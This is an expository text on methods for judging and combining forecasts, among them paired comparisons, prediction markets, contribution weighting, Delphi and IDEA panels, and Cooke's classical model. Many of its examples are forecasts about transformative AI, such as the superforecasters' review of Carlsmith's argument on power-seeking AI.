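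Paired comparisons avoid this problem. Each reader sees two forecasts at a time and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952, turns these choices into a scale by giving each forecast a strength *s*, so that

$$P(\text{a reader prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

Suppose 30 readers compare three forecasts, A, B and C, two at a time. Twenty prefer A to B, 20 prefer B to C, and 24 prefer A to C. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these choices exactly, since 4/(4+2) and 2/(2+1) are both two-thirds and 4/(4+1) is four-fifths. Real choices rarely fit exactly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

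The model would have predicted that 80% of readers would prefer A to C even if nobody had compared the two. This saves a lot of work, because 20 forecasts make 190 pairs. But the model fails if readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by the same margin, since it can only give all three the same strength. The strengths measure how much readers like a forecast, which may have little to do with its accuracy.

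A crowd can rank people as well as forecasts. Its members can nominate or rate the colleagues whose judgment they trust, or they can trade with one another in a prediction market, where the best forecasters should earn the most. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, describe markets that the Good Judgment Project ran with play money. Each share paid $100 if an event happened and nothing if it didn't. In one version, traders bought shares from a computer program that set the price by the formula

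$$\text{price} = \$100 \times \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/250}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/250} + e^{q_{\text{no}}/250}}$$

where the *q*s are the numbers of shares traded on each side. If the price starts at $50, a trader who thinks the event more likely than that can buy 100 "yes" shares for about $55 each, which pushes the price up to about $60. She gains about $4,500 if the event happens and loses about $5,500 if it doesn't. Traders started with $10,000, so one bet of this size could decide much of a person's rank.

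Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, rank people by how much they improve the crowd's average forecast. For a yes-or-no question, they give the crowd a score of *S* = 100 − 100(*x* − *m*)², where *m* is its average forecast and *x* is 1 or 0, so higher is better. The contribution of person *j* over the *N*ⱼ questions she answered is

$$C_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i}\left(S_i - S_i^{-j}\right)$$

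where the second score leaves out her forecast. If three people say 10% and a fourth says 50%, the average is 20%. When the event happens, the crowd scores 36 with the fourth person and 19 without her, so she contributes 17. When it doesn't happen, the scores are 96 and 99, and she contributes −3.

This measure gives credit to people who are right when most of the crowd is wrong, but it can also reward exaggeration. Suppose the true probability is 20%, and one person says 50% while the others say 10%. The others are much closer to the truth, but each can expect to contribute only 0.1 points, while she can expect to contribute 1 because she pulls the average in the right direction. Someone who knew the crowd's forecast was too low could therefore gain by overstating her own.

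### When the majority is right

Suppose 101 people vote on which of two forecasts is better, and each independently has a probability *p* of choosing correctly. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}p^k(1-p)^{101-k}$$

When *p*, each member's chance of being right, is 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time, so a large group can be reliable even if its members are barely better than a coin toss. When *p* is 0.45, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time.

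| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

An organiser therefore has to know whether voters pick the better forecast more than half the time before adding more of them. Most people probably do better than chance when one forecast contains an obvious blunder. They may do worse than chance when the better forecast contradicts a belief they all share, such as that technology never changes society very quickly.

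The calculation also requires the voters to be independent. Suppose they all rely on the same reports about AI, which are sound two-thirds of the time and misleading otherwise. Each voter is right 65% of the time when the reports are sound and 35% when they are misleading, which averages 55% as before. But the majority of 101 voters is now right only 67% of the time, and a majority of a million would do no better, because the majority nearly always follows the reports.

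Copying lowers the crowd's accuracy even more. If 30 of the 101 voters copy one prominent voter who is right 55% of the time, and the other 70 vote independently, the majority is also right only about 55% of the time, because the 31 identical votes nearly always decide the result.

Budescu and Chen cite a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues showing that even mild social influence can make crowds less accurate on simple estimation tasks. When people adjust their answers towards each other's, their errors become more alike, so fewer cancel out.

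But talking to others can also help. For *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for specialists in fields such as medicine and ecology. The participants wrote down private estimates, saw everyone's answers, usually discussed them, and then gave second private estimates. Average accuracy improved substantially in all six workshops, though some of the gain may have come just from having a second try. The participants could exchange information and clear up what the questions meant, which people who only see each other's numbers can't do.

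Chatbots could become a new source of shared errors if many forecasters consult the same one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looks for this on Metaculus. The community's forecasts tended to move towards language models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20, but the link disappeared after the study allowed for both moving towards the truth. This is somewhat reassuring about Metaculus, whose users are unusually skilled, but less so about a public vote on AI forecasts, where more people might treat a chatbot as an authority. Metaculus also uses a median, which might not visibly shift if only a minority of users copied a chatbot.

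### Reputation among peers

Burgman and colleagues also used their workshops to test whether specialists know which of their peers are accurate. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and one another to do on test questions in their field. They then answered five to ten factual questions. The table shows the correlation between a person's average rating from peers and their accuracy. The published signs are reversed here, so a positive figure means higher-rated people were more accurate.

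| Workshop | People | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that reputation is a poor guide to performance. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because in a workshop of 20 people only a correlation above about 0.44 would have been significant. Combining the six workshops, with more weight for the larger ones, gives a correlation of about 0.19 for the first answers and 0.18 for the second, both just short of significance. The true correlation could be higher, because ten questions or fewer are too few to measure accuracy well. But if it is 0.19,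 the higher-rated of two people would be more accurate only about 56% of the time.

Adding raters would not help here as it does with the 55% voters, whose majority becomes reliable in a large group. The ratings were already averages, and participants largely agreed with one another. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.68 to 0.94 with their peers' ratings of them, even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had introduced themselves for about a minute. In every workshop, people with more years of experience got higher ratings. The raters were all using the same information, so a hundred more would have measured reputation more precisely without predicting accuracy any better.

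These questions were about existing facts, and reputation may be an even weaker guide to forecasts of AI. Researchers earn their standing by building systems or proving results, which takes different skills from estimating when a technology will transform the economy. Nominations can also select people for their opinions. Recommendations were a sensible way to find worried participants for the 2023 study of disagreement about AI risk, but an organiser who used them to find the best forecasters would mostly learn what the nominators believe.

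### Finding talent with markets and polls

Crowds do better when the ranking depends on results. In the last season of the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and colleagues compared a prediction market with a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities and the organisers combine them. Poll members worked in teams and could talk, while traders worked alone. The project ran each system once with ordinary forecasters and once with superforecasters. All four crowds answered 136 questions on world politics. The Brier scores below use the doubled scale.

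| Crowd | Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters, market | 404 | 0.215 |
| Ordinary forecasters, polls | 430 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters, market | 122 | 0.173 |
| Superforecasters, polls | 139 | 0.156 |

The small crowds of superforecasters scored about 21% better than crowds three times their size. The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). All of the superforecasters' advantage came from discrimination, since their calibration was no better than the ordinary forecasters'. Teamwork can't fully explain the advantage, which was nearly as large for superforecasters who traded alone. Even two teams of superforecasters, 24 to 28 people in all, beat the combined forecast of the ordinary teams.

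Atanasov and colleagues tested whether markets or polls were better at identifying skilled forecasters. They followed superforecasters who had qualified through one or the other and then all forecast in the same polls the next season. The two groups were about equally accurate, so high earnings in a market are a reasonable sign of skill. But only 21 of these people had newly qualified through markets, so the study could have missed a difference of about 10%.

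Markets were clearly worse than polls at ranking ordinary forecasters. The correlation between a forecaster's rank in one season and her rank in the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. If one person finished ahead of another in the first season, she would do so again about 62% of the time in polls and 56% of the time in markets. Atanasov and colleagues had expected market earnings to be less reliable, because a single large bet can determine a trader's results.

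Budescu and Chen's measure also did well on volunteers' forecasts of current events. They tested it on the 420 people who had answered at least ten of 104 questions, and predicted each event with weights calculated from the other events.

| How the forecasts were combined | Average score (100 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Weights based on each person's own past scores | 77.4 |
| Plain average of everyone | 83.7 |
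| Plain average of people with positive contributions | 86.5 |
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.3 |

Weighting by contribution closed about 28% of the gap between the plain average's score and a perfect score. On 90 later events, using weights based only on events that had already resolved, the method scored 87.9, compared with 83.6 for the plain average. It did worse than the plain average on the 16 economic questions in that set. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a multi-year geopolitical tournament.

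Weighting people by their past scores made the forecast worse. Budescu and Chen point out that forecasts are usually so alike that nearly everyone scores well on some questions and badly on others, so raw scores are a poor measure of who knows more. The volunteers also chose their own questions, and some probably chose easier ones. The Good Judgment Project also gave accurate forecasters more weight, but it standardised their scores first.

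A second test used professional forecasts of the European economy, where giving equal probability to every possible range would score 57.1. Weighting forecasters by contribution raised the average score from 57.9 to 61.0 on inflation. On economic growth, it raised the score from 53.4 to 54.5, still below the equal-probability score. A ranking can bring out knowledge that some forecasters have, but hardly any of them seem to have had any about growth. Only 27% of the forecasters made positive contributions on both inflation and growth, so being among the best on one economic question did not guarantee being useful on another.

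The studies of markets, polls and contributions all relied on questions that resolved. If a market question is about 2060, a trader can profit before then only by selling her shares at a higher price, so her early earnings show how well she predicts the crowd's opinion. Traders also have little reason to tie up their money for decades. At 5% interest, a certain payment of $100 in 2060 is worth only about $19 in 2026. A market on transformative AI would therefore probably have few traders, and it would need a program that always offers to buy and sell shares. In an earlier season, Atanasov and colleagues found that markets with such a program were more accurate than markets without one, especially on questions that attracted few traders.

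### When most of the crowd expects slower progress

Ranking people by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's can favour the less accurate ones, as happened with the 2022 Mathematical Olympiad forecasts. How often this happens depends on how wrong the crowd is. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analysed, this method would have ranked people almost perfectly on FrontierMath, where the median forecast was nearly right, but much less well on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low.

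The method puts two forecasts in the wrong order whenever their midpoint lies between the crowd's figure and the outcome. If individual forecasts follow a bell curve around the crowd's figure, we can calculate how often this happens. The table gives the crowd's error in standard deviations of the individual forecasts.

| Crowd's error | Chance that the forecast closer to the crowd is also closer to the outcome | Share of the crowd that ranks above a perfect forecast |
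|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 38% |
| 1 | 58% | 68% |
| 2 | 50% | 95% |

Even a large error by the crowd doesn't make the ranking worse than chance overall. If progress is much faster than the crowd expects, people who expected even slower progress still rank below the crowd, as they should. But the ranking is almost exactly backwards among people who expected faster progress. The best forecasters would be in that group, and the method would put them near the bottom.

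Voting between forecasts has a similar problem. If most readers expect slow progress and vote for forecasts that match, each of them is right less than half the time on questions where progress is fast, and adding voters makes the wrong result more likely. Budescu and Chen's measure would give credit to the dissenters once questions resolved, but a high score could still reflect a lucky guess about the pace of AI rather than expertise.

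Metaculus's record on AI suggests that its crowd has useful knowledge but also makes shared errors. In 2023 Metaculus compared two ways of combining its users' forecasts. One was the community median, and the other gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result towards 0% or 100%. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the weighted version had a Brier score of 0.182, about 12% better than the median's 0.207. Giving more weight to people with good records seems to have helped, though the study didn't separate its effect from that of making the forecasts more extreme.

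On 88 numerical questions about AI, the median had a slightly lower error than the weighted version (0.096 against 0.103). Spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have given 0.172. This error is the average Brier score for all the questions of the form "will the value be below *x*?" One analyst explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that pushing the forecasts further made them worse.

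The crowd erred in different directions on different kinds of question. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in supercomputing power and in the number of research papers. Pooled across all the questions, their forecasts showed no sign of bias. Moving every forecast towards faster progress to correct the benchmark errors would have made many of the other forecasts worse.

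About 70% of the forecasts in Prieto's analysis did better than spreading the probability evenly. That could still be a good result, because even a perfect forecast for the total of two dice would beat an even spread only two times in three, as a Metaculus researcher pointed out. Forecasts from larger crowds were no more accurate, which suggests that recruiting more people may not help. Each question had between about 25 and 100 forecasters, which may already have been enough to cancel most of their individual errors, but not the errors they shared.

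All this evidence about Metaculus and AI is from 2023, and most of the tournament's questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a much better Brier score of 0.084 for the community in 2026. That score is for a different set of questions, so it doesn't show that the crowd has become better at forecasting AI.

Nobody can yet test whether crowds rank forecasts of transformative AI correctly, because the outcomes aren't known. People can still compare the forecasts' methods. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Epoch AI rated the Samotsvety group's timelines as the most methodologically credible of the judgment-based forecasts it considered. That was the opinion of a few reviewers, and the forecast they preferred may or may not turn out to be the most accurate.

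A closer test could use questions about AI that resolve within a year or two. Researchers could show several hundred people pairs of anonymized forecasts, along with the reasons given for them, and ask them to choose the better one in each pair. Once the questions resolved, researchers could compare the Bradley–Terry strengths estimated from these votes with the forecasts' accuracy. People would have to vote before the outcomes were known and without seeing each other's choices. AI progress would also have to be slower than expected on some of the questions, because otherwise the test might show only whether the voters favor forecasts of fast or slow progress.

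## How well do expert panels judge forecasts, and do they beat crowds?

Members of a small panel have time to read the reasoning behind a forecast and question each other about it, which people in a large crowd rarely do. That ought to produce better judgments, but there is little evidence either way for AI. The organisers of the best-known AI panels reported no test of their members' judgment. The few studies that compared experts with forecasters mostly found small differences or did not compare like with like. Fields such as nuclear safety have better evidence, because analysts there test experts on questions with known answers.

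### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method for forecasting. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer privately, usually with reasons. The facilitator then circulates a summary without names, and the experts revise their answers. This repeats until the answers change little between rounds, and the facilitator reports the median and the spread. Because the experts don't know who said what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, who can then change her mind without embarrassment.

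A panel's results depend heavily on the facilitator, who decides what the experts see. In the 2020 study of research priorities by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts answered four open questions at any length. The facilitators merged similar answers, grouped them, and listed the groups by how much they seemed to interest the participants. The experts then rated everything once, and nobody revised a rating after seeing the others' ratings, so the published averages are closer to survey results than to those of a full Delphi study.

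IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", lets the experts discuss their estimates. Each expert first researches the question alone and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible probabilities and a best estimate. The facilitator shows everyone's estimates without names, and the group discusses why they differ. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

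Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a company will deploy a certain kind of AI system by 2028. Their estimates are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which average 36%. When they discuss the question, the expert who said 80% says that a limited trial would count as deployment. The others hadn't considered this, and the group's revised estimates are 50%, 55%, 60%, 60% and 75%, which average 60%. The discussion has removed an error that averaging would have kept if she read the question's rules correctly, but it has spread her mistake to the other four if she didn't.

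Burgman and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand that followed much the same sequence, and average accuracy rose in all of them. But the experts were answering factual questions, and someone in the room may have known the answers.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model keeps experts' answers private and gives more weight to the experts who do well on seed questions. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanoes and the World Health Organization's estimates of disease from contaminated food.

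The analyst first writes seed questions from the experts' own field. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one, so the low and high figures form a 90% interval.

Imagine an expert whose 90% intervals contain the true answer on only four of ten seed questions. If she were calibrated and the questions were independent, the chance of doing this badly would be

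$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{10-k} \approx 0.00015$$

or about once in 7,000 times. It is far more likely that her intervals are too narrow.

Cooke's own test uses the middle figure as well. The three figures divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If *p*ᵢ are these expected shares and *s*ᵢ the shares observed over *N* questions, the analyst calculates

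$$2N\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

For a calibrated expert, this number roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's statistical accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a number at least as large by chance. Suppose three of our expert's six misses fall below her low figure and three above her high one, and the other four true values split evenly around her middle figure. The formula gives 15.0, and her score is 0.0018. This is higher than 1 in 7,000 partly because the test also counts other kinds of poor calibration, such as middle figures that are always too high.

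An expert could be well calibrated and useless if she gave enormous intervals, so the model also measures how informative her answers are. The analyst sets a plausible range for each question and works out what shares *r*ᵢ of it lie in the expert's four ranges. Her informativeness on the question is

$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

which grows as her intervals become narrower. Multiplying the two scores gives her weight. In the example below, each interval sits in the middle of the plausible range.

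| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the low figure, in the two middle ranges, above the high figure | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Part of the plausible range inside the 90% interval | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Informativeness | 0.37 | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| Share of the total weight | 32% | 68% | 0.3% |

B gets twice as much weight as A because her calibration is nearly as good and her intervals are half as wide. C's narrow intervals can't make up for missing the answer so often. The model usually gives someone like C no weight, because it excludes experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. With the right cutoff, an expert maximizes her long-run expected weight only by stating what she believes.

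Ten seed questions can reveal overconfidence as severe as C's, but not milder overconfidence. If an expert's "90%" intervals contain the true answer only 70% of the time, they will typically contain seven of the ten answers, and a calibrated expert's intervals will contain seven or fewer 7% of the time.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had statistical accuracy scores below 0.05. If all the experts had been calibrated, about 16 would have scored that low. Half scored below 0.005. Still, 25 of the studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score, so an analyst who tested the experts could usually find one to rely on.

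Weighting experts by performance gave the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, ahead of weighting them equally or averaging their low, middle and high figures. But this comparison favours performance weights, because the analysts tested them on the same seed questions they used to calculate them. For a fairer test, researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split, which means 1,022 splits for a study with ten seed questions. Performance weights still beat equal weights, and their lead grew as researchers used more questions to set them.

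These results are encouraging for anyone choosing among experts, though nearly all the data come from people who use Cooke's method professionally. The results show only that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. The questions the experts were recruited to answer rarely resolve during a study, so researchers usually can't check whether weighting the experts improved those answers.

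### What would count as a seed question for transformative AI?

Seed questions must come from the experts' own field. In an early test of the model, Cooke and two colleagues found that performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict performance on questions from the experts' profession. Experienced and inexperienced experts did about equally well outside their field, but the experienced ones did much better within it. Testing AI researchers on city populations would therefore reveal little about how well they judge questions about AI.

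Questions about AI with known answers have other problems. Specialists may already know any published figure, so the analyst needs unpublished results or events due within a few months. Next quarter's revenue at an AI company would qualify, but it may have little to do with whether AI will transform the economy by 2050. People who use the classical model suggest asking the client beforehand whether she would ignore the difference if one expert did very well on the seed questions and another very badly. If she would, the questions are useless. Someone who relies on expert forecasts about 2050 might well ignore such a difference on questions about this year's benchmarks.

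The pace of AI progress also undermines the statistics, which treat the questions as independent. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals contain the answer 97% of the time in ordinary periods, but only 40% of the time in the one period in eight when progress surprises her. Over many periods her intervals contain 90% of the answers, so she is calibrated. But if all ten seed questions come from one period, there is an 8% chance that her intervals contain four or fewer of the answers, compared with 1 in 7,000 if the questions were independent. Cooke's model would then give her almost no weight because of a single surprise.

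Drawing seed questions from several periods would reduce this problem, but the analyst would still be deciding whom to trust on forecasts spanning decades by testing them on forecasts spanning months.

### Seventy years between two questions

Before weighting experts' answers, a panel has to know how each expert interpreted the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two milestones. The first was when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second was "full automation of labor", when machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

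The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of automating all occupations by 2116, about 70 years later than the equivalent date for all tasks. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers answered the question about occupations after considering four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and this may have reminded them of obstacles they didn't think of when asked about "every task".

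*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same kind of gap in another survey. The 352 researchers who responded in 2016 also put the automation of labour much later, giving it a 50% chance of happening within 122 years.

Question wording has a large effect on forecasts, even compared with news. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. That shift was smaller than the gap between the dates forecasters gave when asked about tasks and when asked about occupations.

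Surveys also differ in whether they fix the date or the probability. For example, respondents might estimate either the chance of human-level AI within 20 years or the number of years until that chance reaches 50%. AI Impacts divided its 2016 respondents between these versions, and people thought the two versions produced different answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) objects that no statistical analysis supported this difference, and that it was unclear which version gave more accurate forecasts.

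When a panel compares one expert's forecast of 2047 with another's of 2116, the dates may therefore differ because the experts answered different questions. The panel could ask each expert both questions and have her explain any difference between her two answers.

### Superforecasters review an argument about AI risk

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a catastrophe by 2070 would follow from six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Open Philanthropy then paid Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the argument and give their own probabilities.

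| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
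| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |
| All six, as stated | 5% | 1% |

A single number from the crowd would have hidden most of this disagreement. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They were much less worried about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. Research to resolve the disagreement should therefore focus more on whether society would contain a dangerous system than on whether companies will build one.

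The panel's figures don't fit together very well. Its answers to the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% it gave for the whole argument. Medians don't have to multiply exactly, because a different person may give the median answer to each question. But the panel also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. The later deadline and the different definition explain some of the difference from 1%, but the way Good Judgment phrased the question probably mattered too.

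The procedure resembled IDEA. Reviewers worked alone, then debated the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform. Everyone could make a final update in May 2023. Good Judgment chose people for their forecasting records, and some also had expertise in AI. Good Judgment did not test whether they were good at finding errors in an argument.

Carlsmith changed his mind only slightly. He didn't find most of the reviewers' arguments convincing, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers on such distant events. He also considered the last premise partly an ethical question, on which a forecasting record gives someone little authority.

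### Judges who pay to have their minds changed

Two funders ran AI essay contests and judged the entries themselves. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead offered large prizes for analysis that changed the probabilities he published. The Future Fund was a grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

| Beckstead's question | His probability | Probability that would win $500,000 |
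|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control over it cause an existential catastrophe? | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 2100? | 60% | 30% |

By Bayes' rule, moving from 15% to 7% requires evidence that is 2.3 times as likely if there is no catastrophe as if there is one. The other changes in the table require likelihood ratios between 2.2 and 3.5. These ratios aren't extreme, but a careful judge may already have accounted for most of the public evidence.

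Beckstead recognised that entrants might not trust a funder to admit it had spent tens of millions of dollars on a mistake, so he planned for a panel of superforecasters, chosen by Good Judgment, to independently review some of the most popular entries and identify any that deserved a prize. He conceded that superforecasters had shown greater accuracy only on shorter-term events, and described them as a lay jury of "smart, calibrated, impartial people". The plan would have shown how often two panels agreed, but FTX went bankrupt, and he wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

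Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller contest with $225,000 in prizes, judged by employees from two of its teams. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants couldn't tailor their entries to one judge's beliefs, but it published the range of the judges' probabilities. These ran from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

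In the first round, blind grading removed entries that weren't made in good faith. The judges then chose at least 24 finalists, and six winners from among them. They based 67% of the decision on how much an essay changed their beliefs and 33% on how much it clarified the underlying concepts.

Judging essays by how much they change the judges' views is a reasonable way to find useful essays, but it is an odd test of accuracy. A strong case for a 25% chance of AGI by 2043 should raise the estimate of a judge who starts at 10% and lower the estimate of one who starts at 45%. It would barely change the estimate of a judge who already believed 25%, even if that figure was right.

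Jason Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that he could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners from the contest's 135 entries. In a comment on the announcement, he said the winning entries hadn't collectively changed the judges' views much. He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the judges had wanted the best challenges to their own position.

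Open Philanthropy could have measured how much the result depended on the judges by having a second panel pick winners from the same 24 finalists. Two panels choosing six winners at random would have 1.5 in common on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. If the panels had agreed on four, that would have shown that they were responding to something in the essays, but not that the essays were correct.

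### Epoch's staff rate the timelines

For its 2023 review of timelines, Epoch AI asked each staff member how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem. It then rescaled each person's answers into weights that added up to one, and averaged the weights across the team.

| Model | Average weight | Chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 |
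|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (compares AI training with the computation in brains and evolution) | 0.50 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors (treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts) | 0.28 | 11% |
| Phase transitions (extends the history of sudden changes in economic growth) | 0.16 | 8% |
| Insights (estimates how many of the necessary discoveries people have made) | 0.03 | 8% |
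| Whole brain emulation (estimates when computers could simulate a brain) | 0.03 | 25% |

The judges disagreed a lot. One gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and semi-informative priors 0.08, while another gave them 0.42 and 0.50. Applying their weights to the last column gives about a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 for the first judge and 26% for the second. Epoch AI published the individual weights, so readers can see how much the average depended on who worked there.

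The team also weighted forecasts that people made by judgment, without an explicit model, giving Samotsvety 0.40, Metaculus 0.23, and the AI Impacts survey 0.08. The combined median was 2045 for these forecasts and 2089 for the models, so the choice of which category to trust mattered more than most choices within a category.

Epoch AI warned readers not to take the weights too literally. It used its own staff as the judges and didn't report testing them on earlier models or forecasts. An organiser could run a small test of this kind by removing the names from old essays that made predictions about AI for, say, 2025, asking judges to rank the essays by their reasoning, and comparing the rankings with what happened. She would need judges who didn't remember the essays, and would have to try to stop them from marking down an argument just because its conclusion now looks wrong.

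### The claim that forecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

People often justify preferring forecasters to experts by claiming that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than American intelligence analysts with access to secret information. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022) looked for every study that compared forecasters with experts and found that the evidence for this claim was weak.

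The usually cited study, by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market for intelligence analysts. On 139 questions, the project's best method had an average error of 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' market's 0.23. But that method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment confirmed to Leech and Yagudin that the study had no group of only superforecasters.

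The method also combined forecasts differently, giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the result towards 0% or 100%. For example, pushing a forecast from 70% to 84% cuts the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.03 if the event happens and raises it from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't. This improves the average score when such events happen more than about 77% of the time. The analysts had to rely on a market with apparently little trading. Goldstein and colleagues found that the analysts' market was about as accurate as the Good Judgment Project's own market.

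Leech and Yagudin conclude that part of the 35% probably came from how the project combined its forecasts. They report that a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The project's researchers picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several of their other methods came within 2% of it.

The analysts may not have been experts on the questions either. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on forecasting in government, wrote in reply to the review that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price of the rouble. The analysts could choose their questions, but outsiders don't know whether they chose ones in their own fields.

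A fairer study would compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts and combine both sets of forecasts in the same way. Leech and Yagudin found only one, an unpublished extension of a study about disease, in which the forecasters did about 3% better. If a typical Brier score is 0.20, that is a difference of 0.006. By MacKay's test, if the two crowds' forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, it would take about 1,100 questions to be confident that such a difference wasn't luck. The best study they found comparing forecasters with health professionals also reported similar accuracy.

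They suspected, with 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in complex fields such as machine learning, because forecasters need to understand how AI systems improve. Specialists later predicted AI benchmarks better than superforecasters did, which fits this view, although they may have done so because they expected fast progress in general. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected to pitting the two groups against each other and argued that combining them gives the best results.

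### Panels and markets on the same scientific claims

A programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, came closer to comparing panels with crowds directly. It asked two projects to judge how likely the same published findings in the social and behavioural sciences were to hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. The repliCATS project put people into small groups that followed the IDEA protocol. Replication Markets had participants answer surveys and trade on the outcomes.

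Using the same claims keeps differences in difficulty from distorting the comparison. But the projects recruited different people and rewarded them differently, so a gap in accuracy wouldn't show whether discussion or trading was responsible. Small differences would also be hard to detect. Suppose one method is right about 75% of claims and the other about 70%, and they disagree on a quarter of them. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 800 repeated studies, each of which can take months.

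Participants in the panels wrote down why they doubted a finding, which a market price doesn't show. A sceptical reader can check those reasons, for example whether the sample really was too small. For AI forecasts that won't resolve for decades, the reasons may be more useful than a slight gain in accuracy.

The table compares crowds with two kinds of panel on the points that matter most to someone assessing such forecasts.

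| | Large crowd | Panel with discussion | Experts weighted by seed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good on many near-term questions, but keeps errors that most members share | Discussion improved answers to factual questions; no one has tested it on judging AI forecasts | Better than equal weights on other seed questions; untested on distant AI questions |
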